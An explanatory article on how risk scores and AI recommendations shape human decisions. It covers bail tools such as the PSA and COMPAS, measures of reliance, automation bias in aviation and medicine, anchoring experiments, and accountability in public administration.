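# How predictive models shape the decisions of the people who use them

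## What a decision aid shows, and how its influence is measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and universities use them. Some are checklists that an official adds up by hand, and others are machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs. Their effect on the people they score depends on what the official does after seeing the output.

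*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a simple case, bail decisions in Kentucky in the early 2010s. After an arrest, a court employee interviewed the defendant, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about criminal record, current charge and personal circumstances, added up the points and telephoned a judge. The total could range from 0 to 24, but the employee told the judge only whether the risk level was "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 or more). Within a few minutes, the judge decided whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. From June 2011, a state law added to the call a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The judge could reject it with a few words, such as "flight risk".

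### Prediction, category and recommendation

A prediction is a model's estimate of how likely an outcome is. It does not include a recommendation. A prediction of a bad outcome, such as rearrest, is usually called a risk score, and it may be shown as a number or a category. Categories give less information than numbers. Kentucky defendants with 6 points and with 13 points were both labeled "moderate", so a judge who heard that label knew the risk was above "low" but not by how much.

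Somebody has to choose the rule that turns a prediction into a recommended action. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions provide to judges, shows the prediction and the recommendation separately. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but a local grid converts the scores into a recommendation. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them and the recommendation. Courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the grid's contents together, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the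 PSA.

Different places assign different risk levels to the same predictions. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts a defendant who scores 4 on both scales in Level 1. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts a defendant with the same scores in risk level 4 out of 5. The two places number their levels differently, so the labels do not translate exactly, but the defendant is at the lowest level in Calaveras County and near the highest in New Orleans.

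Albright sorts the possible arrangements into four settings, from least to most reliant on a model:

- **No model.** The official decides without any algorithmic information.
- **Prediction only.** The official sees a risk score and decides what to make of it.
- **Prediction plus recommendation.** The official also sees a proposed action, and may reject it.
- **Rule-bound outcome.** A rule converts the prediction directly into the result, and no official has discretion.

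A decision aid gives either a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation. Well-known estimates of how much better an algorithm could do than judges compare decisions made without a model to decisions dictated by a rule, a choice courts rarely face. Studies of aids that were actually introduced usually compare decisions made with the aid to decisions made without a model. They often cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommendation, because both were introduced at the same time. Kentucky is useful to researchers because it introduced predictions before recommendations.

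### Two steps inside a decision

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divide an official's decision into two steps. The official first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty in a bail hearing or support for low-income applicants for government home-improvement loans. Later events can show whether the estimate was accurate, but the weighing has no correct answer in that sense. Green and Chen argue that a systematic shift in how officials weigh risk amounts to a change in public policy.

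Supporters of decision aids generally assume that an aid improves people's estimates without changing how they weigh them. Green and Chen tested, in an experiment with laypeople, whether an aid changes both. They ruled out the possibility that it changes only the weighing, because earlier research had found that risk scores affect people's estimates. That seems right for a score shown by itself, but it is less clear for a recommendation given to a judge who already knows the score.

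Albright's model of the bail decision makes the two steps easy to see. A judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, and P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who owes money bail will stay in jail. The costs are the harms the judge expects to suffer, mainly to reputation.

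Suppose, for illustration, that P(detention) is 0.5 and the cost of detention is 2, so the right side of the inequality is 1.0. Suppose also that the cost of misconduct is 4. A judge who estimates the risk of misconduct at 20% gets 0.8 on the left side and releases the defendant without money bail. If a risk score raises that estimate to 30%, the left side becomes 1.2 and the judge sets money bail. But the estimate could also stay at 20% while the word "high" makes the judge dread a rearrest more, raising the cost of misconduct from 4 to 6. The left side is again 1.2, and the judge again sets money bail. Both cases produce the same recorded decision, so to tell them apart a researcher also has to collect the judge's estimate of the risk.

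### Measuring the influence

The simplest measure is adherence, the share of cases in which the person decides as the aid suggests. An override is a decision against the suggestion. A judge who follows 70 recommendations out of 100 has an adherence rate of 70% and an override rate of 30%. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022*, for example, includes an adherence rate, which compares the release conditions judges ordered with the PSA's recommendation category.

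Adherence, the rate at which decisions match an aid's recommendations, can be high even when the aid has no influence. Suppose that an aid recommends release for 100 defendants and that the judge would have released 80 of them anyway. Adherence will be 80% even if the judge never looks at the recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reflects this in its model of a judge, where the rate of agreement with the aid is at least as high as the chance that the aid changes the decision of a judge who leaned the other way.

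One remedy is to count only disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that decision-makers pick the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. To identify disagreements, experimenters often ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, of which 20 used this sequence and 20 used novices as participants. Officials at work do not usually write down an answer before seeing the advice, so these figures come mostly from the laboratory.

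Many judgements are numbers, and people may move only part of the way towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a count of switched answers does not suit such cases, whereas the weight of advice does:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a caseworker first puts a risk at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 70% and settles on 55%, the weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. Values below 0 (moving away from the advice) and above 1 (overshooting it) also occur. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the weight becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model's estimate had been 42% and the caseworker's final answer 45%, a shift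 of five percentage points would have produced a weight of 2.5.

The same paper interprets the weight by assuming that people average their own estimate with the advice in proportion to how precise they think each is. Under that assumption, a weight of 0.5 means that they regard the two, rightly or wrongly, as equally precise, and 0.75 means that they regard the advice as three times as precise as their own estimate.

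Some decisions have neither a recorded first estimate nor a correct answer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions in a field experiment on college admissions, where officers balance several aims in choosing a class. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* uses a measure called algorithmic sensitivity, which is the change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a more favourable score for the same person. In the paper's illustration, decisions are favourable 40% of the time when the higher score is shown and 30% of the time when the lower one is shown, so the sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. Zero means that the choice of score makes no difference on average, and a negative value means that a more favourable score makes a favourable decision less likely.

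An officer cannot judge the same application twice independently, so the researcher has to randomly choose which of two scores the officer sees for each application and compare the average decisions across many applicants. If the two scores come from equally accurate models, any sensitivity to the score means that an applicant's chances depend partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

### Why the model's accuracy does not settle the accuracy of the decisions

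Suppose now that there is a correct answer, and only two possible ones. Let p be the model's accuracy, f_right the share of its correct outputs that people follow, and f_wrong the share of its wrong outputs that people follow. The accuracy of the final decisions is

joint accuracy = p × f_right + (1 − p) × (1 − f_wrong)

Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which people accepted correct advice plus the share in which they overrode wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, a model has an accuracy of 0.9, and people follow 95% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895, slightly below the model's accuracy alone, even though people caught 40% of its errors. If they follow only 85% of the same model's correct outputs, joint accuracy falls to 0.765 + 0.04 = 0.805.

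At this accuracy, correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even a small tendency to override good advice cancels the gain from catching errors. A weaker model can also lead to better decisions. Suppose p is only 0.8 but the model's mistakes are easy to spot, so people follow 98% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones (these figures are also invented). Joint accuracy is then 0.784 + 0.14 = 0.924.

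The overall adherence rate also does not show how accurate a person's decisions are. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues give the example of a model that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who follows it in 7 out of 10. Accuracy is 100% if the person overrides the model's three errors, but 40% if they override three correct recommendations. A person who cannot tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, and overrides it in three cases at random, can expect 58% accuracy, less than the 70% from always following the model.

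Joint accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. In an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. Some were shown that the AI's photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. These participants followed the advice more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Following such advice more often tends to improve the average result, but it also means accepting more of the AI's errors.

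In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated how people handle right and wrong advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They looked only at cases in which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. Correct opposing advice came up in 21% of all cases and wrong opposing advice in 13%. Per 100 cases, the advice therefore corrected about seven answers and spoiled between two and three. People rejected correct advice in about 14, so in these data ignoring good advice led to more errors than accepting bad advice.

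Court records seldom allow such a tally. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody observes whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature alone, so this outcome is missing for exactly the defendants the judge treated more strictly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) treats this as the key challenge in evaluating the PSA.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and framing

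Automation bias means following an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. It raises f_wrong. Algorithm aversion means giving a model less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err, and it lowers f_right. The adherence rate alone cannot establish either one, because a high or low rate may be a sensible response to the model.

Framing is how a prediction is presented to the user, as distinct from the information it carries. It consists of the prediction's wording, its format, any default attached to it, and its stated accuracy, which is the accuracy users are told the model has. The Calaveras grid labels a score of 4 for new criminal activity "68% Likely Arrest Free", in line with *Promoting Success*, APPR's guidance on the PSA, which words scores as a likelihood of success. A form that gave the same defendant a 32% chance of a new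 arrest would convey the same estimate. If judges who read one version released more defendants than judges who read the other, better information could not explain the difference.

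## How the claim that officials defer to computers arose

The claim that officials defer to computers rests on research into aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers were navigating, calculating fuel-efficient routes and monitoring systems for faults, and the industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers also led to new errors. They called this automation bias and divided it into omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice.

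### The simulator experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and the action to take, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

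Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one person followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

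The aided group nevertheless did better overall:

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong or gave no prompt. Someone who followed the aid every time would have scored 88, more than the average person working without it. Because the comparison group faced the same events, the experiment is good evidence that an aid can make people less vigilant, but not that they would have done better without it.

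Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

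Those flights had no comparison group without the alert system. The same article mentions a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft. When describing their decisions, these pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. So a professional's sincere account of having checked the evidence may be wrong.

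### Belief in the machine and the saving of effort

Researchers have offered two main explanations for these errors. The first is that people believe the machine is better than they are. Aviation Today's article describes this as a kind of obedience to an authority that people assume is smarter than they are. The second is that people save effort. Watching gauges is tedious, and it seems unnecessary when an aid is usually right. Skitka also compared the aid to a teammate, since people tend to work less hard when they share a task.

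The student experiment gives some support to both. Participants who believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it let them offload responsibility (0.66). For omission errors, both correlations were 0.44. But these figures come from only 39 people, who gave their opinions after the trials, and those who held one belief may well have tended to hold the other.

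The first explanation also needs some care, because the aided group did not think the machine was infallible. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They may still have thought it more reliable than their own monitoring, which would have been reasonable for most of the 100 events.

The explanations suggest different remedies, and Skitka's second experiment tried several. In it, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, all with the aid. On average, they made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Neither figure changed when students had a second crew member, when the word "Verify" was added to every instruction on the screen, or when training told them they must check each instruction. Training that explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59,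 compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but did not reduce omission errors.

When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

### From the cockpit to the hearing room

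A second person and a duty to check are also the usual safeguards in law. In the United States, someone who loses a public benefit can generally ask for a hearing where an official reconsiders the decision. In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that computers were making such hearings much less useful, partly because hearing officers tend to presume that a computer system is infallible.

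Citron argues that claimants were at a disadvantage before their hearings began. An agency has to tell people why it is acting against them, but some agencies' systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a claimant could not tell whether the computer had the wrong facts or was applying the wrong rule. At the hearing, the claimant had little evidence to persuade an officer who already believed that computers rarely make mistakes. If the officer deferred, they would repeat the computer's decision without checking it.

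An expert who understood the software could challenge the officer's presumption, but Citron thought that courts would seldom require agencies to pay for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges weigh the benefits of an extra procedure against its costs. Citron objected that this test compares a large one-time cost with the benefit in a single case, even though the benefit builds up over many cases. In an invented example, it costs $100,000 to work out how a benefits program reaches its decisions, and one family is disputing $3,000 in food stamps. The expense is hard to justify for that family alone, but if the same faulty rule has cost 1,000 families $3,000 each, $3 million is at stake.

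Citron's broader remedy was to move some of the checking out of the hearing. The article calls this an inquisitorial model of quality control, and it would rely less on individual claimants and their opponents to find errors. It does not depend on hearing officers becoming more sceptical, which is an advantage if people defer to computers as readily as the simulator experiments suggest.

The systems that Citron described made serious errors. The Colorado Benefits Management System, which started in September 2004, issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the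 launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

These figures measure the system's errors, not how often officials noticed them. In Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, an eligibility worker reviewed the computer's recommended decision before issuing the final one. Citron reports that workers in Colorado had to enter fictitious data to work around the system's errors. These workers knew the computer was wrong, so they were hardly deferring to it blindly, but they apparently had no better way to get the right result from it.

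Citron drew on human-factors research into the psychology of people working with machines, including a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, *Humans and Automation*. The conditions in that research were very different from those in a hearing. The students in Skitka's experiment had seconds to respond while a joystick task took up most of their attention, whereas a hearing officer has more time and a claimant present to point out the contrary evidence.

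How much a hearing helps depends on why people make commission errors. Skitka distinguished two possible reasons: people do not look for other information, or they see it and give it too little weight. A hearing should correct the first problem, because it puts the other information in front of the officer, but it would do much less about the second.

### From coded rules to predictive models

Most of Citron's examples were systems that applied rules or matched records, not predictive models. The Colorado system applied eligibility rules that programmers had written into it. The "No Fly" program compared travellers' names with a list, and reportedly mislabeled about 1,500 airline passengers a week as terrorists. The Federal Parent Locator Service matched databases to find parents who owed child support. Citron also mentioned some systems closer to prediction, such as one that gave international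 travellers a terror-risk score.

The difference matters because an official can show that a coded rule is wrong. If the law sets no income limit for cancer patients and the computer applies one, the computer has made a mistake. A risk score is harder to dispute. If a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of rearrest and the defendant is not rearrested, the estimate may still have been sound. An official who doubts the estimate has no statute to compare it with, and no equivalent of the accurate gauges in Skitka's simulator. Officials may be more likely to defer in such cases, but it is also harder to tell when deferring is a mistake.

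In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Madalina Busuioc, a scholar of public administration, extended the argument to machine-learning models that inform officials' decisions. She was interested in accountability, which she defined as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others, who can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. A judge who sentences a defendant after seeing a risk score is accountable in this sense, because higher courts, the press and the public can ask for reasons.

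If the judge simply accepts the score, however, the person who has to answer for the decision is no longer, in practice, the one who made it. The judge can truthfully say that the score was high but may be unable to explain why. The company that built the model made many of the important choices, but it never appears in court. Busuioc also cites earlier work suggesting that automated tools can act as "moral buffers", which allow people to feel less responsible for their decisions.

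Busuioc gives two reasons why officials might fail to question a model. They may be unable to because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret, or they may be unwilling to because of automation bias. The first problem is easy to document. In one Wisconsin case, a judge referred to a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, when imposing six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Neither the court nor the defendant knew how the tool calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this did not violate the defendant's right to due process.

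Busuioc mainly recommends that public bodies prefer models that users can understand. This would help officials who want to question a score, but it might do little for those who don't. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges they could read and knew to be accurate, and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

Busuioc does not think that deference excuses anyone, either. Officials who use a model remain responsible for the outcome, and managers are responsible for buying tools that let staff give proper reasons. But the argument weakens the common reassurance that a decision is safe because a human makes it. European data protection law, for example, gives people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, and treats human intervention as a safeguard. If the human routinely defers, a decision can fall outside those protections even though the model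 effectively determines it.

This all depends on how often officials defer, and Busuioc was cautious about that. She called automation bias well documented in psychology but said only that models "could conceivably" lead to unjustified deference among officials. She also complained of a lack of robust studies on how algorithms affect the people who use them. The main experiment she cited on risk scores, published by Green and Chen in 2019, used laypeople. By then, judges in Kentucky had been receiving risk levels for about a decade and benefits workers had been reviewing computer recommendations for longer, but the evidence about how people respond to automation still came mostly from pilots, students and volunteers. Busuioc later helped fill this gap by running experiments in the Netherlands with Saar Alon-Barkat.

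### The evidence since then

By 2026 there was much more research, though little of it was about officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It repeats both older explanations, that people may miss signs of an error and that they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

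To illustrate the role of mental shortcuts, the report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. According to the report's summary, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The original paper supports this, but its results are more mixed than the summary suggests.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, and with each one a figure that was supposedly the work of an AI. In reality the researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so that they could control the errors. The participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly varied three things:

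- **Effort.** Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- **First impressions.** The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Payment.** Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to enter the right value accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong figures, and on these tables the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

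Neither of the other two changes had a meaningful effect. The result for first impressions is surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Here, people who had seen three wrong figures treated the next seven in much the same way as those who had seen three correct ones. They may not have realised the first three were wrong, since nobody told them.

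The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the evidence on effort. Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how carefully they check. The researchers also measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, in a survey a week before the task.

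It is also hard to tell how much of the behaviour was deference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Many probably accepted a wrong figure because they could not tell it was wrong, and would have struggled just as much without a suggestion. Unlike Skitka's study, the experiment had no comparison group working without suggestions, so it cannot separate deference from an inability to spot the error. In one difficult table, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's figure even though it was correct, which is the opposite of automation bias.

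Online workers who know little about a task and have little stake in it may also be a poor guide to how professionals behave. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and so have a reason to hurry. Among the studies that found a bias, it was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work.

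These studies are few and varied, and in some of them experts also showed automation bias. The survey also notes that most of the studies that found the bias asked people to make predictions, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, and that the difficulty of this task may encourage deference. Judges have the kind of experience that was associated with less deference in these studies, but they also have to make these difficult predictions.

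## How a score and its stated accuracy move a person's own estimate

A risk score can change an official's estimate even when the official disagrees with the score and sincerely believes they reached their own conclusion. One way this happens is anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later estimate toward it.

### How anchoring works

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel that always stopped at either 10 or 65. The participants then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had spun 65 guessed 45%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but usually not far enough.

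Suppose a probation officer sees a score that gives someone a 70% chance of rearrest. The officer first asks whether 70% is right, which draws attention to facts that fit a high figure, such as earlier arrests. The officer then notices reasons to go lower, such as a steady job, and reduces the estimate until it seems plausible. If anything from 40% to 60% would seem plausible, the officer stops at 60%. A colleague who read the same file but first saw a score of 30% would work upwards and stop at 40%. Their estimates differ by 20 percentage points because they saw different scores, even though neither of them copied the score they saw.

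Researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index, the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the numbers the groups saw. For the wheel, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 36%. Unlike the weight of advice, which requires a first estimate from each person, the index can measure the effect of a number that people see before they form a view.

Professionals' estimates also shift toward a number they have just seen. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents visit a house and value it after reading a booklet with either a high or a low asking price. The gap between the two groups' average valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of property. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, judges rolled rigged dice before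 proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number proposed five months on average, and those who rolled a high number proposed eight.

The dice had nothing to do with the crime, so any effect they had was a mistake. But a risk score usually contains some information about the person, so moving towards it may be sensible. This becomes a bias only when people move further than the score's accuracy justifies.

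### Recidivism predictions

Two sets of experiments from 2019 tested how predictions of reoffending affect people's judgements, and their results seem at first to conflict. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit a crime within two years. After each prediction, they saw a model's yes-or-no prediction for that defendant and a reminder that the model was right for 68% of defendants, and then answered again.

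Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), partly because they already agreed with the model 72% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the model's answer 340 times (23%). Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still below the model's 68%.

When participants disagreed with the model, its predictions of crime seem to have been at least as persuasive as its predictions of no crime. In 1,149 cases a participant predicted a crime and the model did not, and in 309 cases the reverse was true. After participants saw the model's advice, the first kind of disagreement fell by 18% and the second by 26%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that the effect of the advice was biased towards predicting no crime, because 260 of the 390 changes went in that direction. But the model predicted crime less often than the participants did, so its advice had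 more chances to change an answer to no crime.

In further experiments, researchers tried to make people use the advice more. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended had no detectable effect, even when the model's early predictions were mostly right or mostly wrong. But with only 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Participants became more responsive to the advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct answers.

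*The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment* (Vaccaro and Waldo, 2019) also begins with a result that suggests scores have little influence. Vaccaro and Waldo showed 225 online workers descriptions of 40 Broward County defendants. Workers who also saw each defendant's score from COMPAS, the commercial tool used in the Wisconsin case, predicted reoffending correctly 51.0% of the time. Workers who didn't see the scores were right 54.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time.

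In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and showed another group the score raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then rated the same defendants' risk on a similar scale. Their ratings averaged 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones. The anchoring index averaged 57%, meaning that the difference between the two groups' ratings was more than half the difference between the scores they saw.

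These results are compatible. An accurate score is often close to what a person already thinks, so even a strong influence changes their estimate little. Raising or lowering the score by three points creates a gap, which makes its influence easier to see. The experiments also measured different things. A person who raises an estimate of the risk from 20% to 40% will still predict that the defendant won't reoffend, so their answer to a yes-or-no question stays the same. Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change, as it does if a score leads people to change ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones.

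The order of events may also matter. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants had already answered, and could still see their answer when the advice appeared. That answer may itself have acted as an anchor. Vaccaro and Waldo's participants saw the score with the description, before answering. Neither team varied the order, so it is unclear how much of the difference the order explains.

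Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment does not quite establish that the score's influence on participants' estimates was a cognitive bias, as they describe it. Participants believed they were seeing real COMPAS scores and could not have known that the researchers had altered them, so it was reasonable to give a recognised risk tool some weight. To show that participants gave it too much, the researchers would have needed to compare the score's influence with that of a number participants knew to be random, or with the weight that the tool's accuracy justified. The experiment does show that people fail to correct a score that is three points too high or too low, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to catch errors.

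All these participants were online workers, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that their results may not carry over to experts. Medical experiments provide some of the missing evidence about experts.

### Pathologists and radiologists

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds for half of the images.

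The researchers measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, they checked whether each estimate put the sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted automation bias when an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. For anchoring, they measured how closely the expert's second estimate followed the AI's, whether or not it crossed the 25% line. An expert who moved from 60% to 50% because of the AI would show anchoring but not automation bias.

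In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, automation bias led an expert to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong answer. The AI therefore seems to have spoiled slightly more answers about the 25% threshold than it corrected. But the average error in the experts' percentage estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the exact percentage or the threshold matters more.

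To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the second estimate from the other two:

second estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The AI's number had almost as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate. With a ten-second limit, its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases both with and without the limit, but the average error in those cases was larger with it (28 points rather than 19).

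The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group estimated the images twice without it. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart. Since the experts' and the AI's estimates were based on the same tissue, some second estimates would have been closer to the AI's number even if nobody had seen it. Some of the 38 cases of automation bias may also have been ordinary inconsistency.

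The AI's estimate was closer to the truth in 297 cases and the expert's in 234, so it would have been sensible for an expert to give the two roughly equal weight. The weight of 0.44 that experts gave the AI's estimate is therefore not obviously too high. It is more worrying that they still gave it a weight of 0.30 when it was worse than their own, compared with 0.74 when it was better.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

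| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that put the category too high. They were also less confident in their own ratings, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

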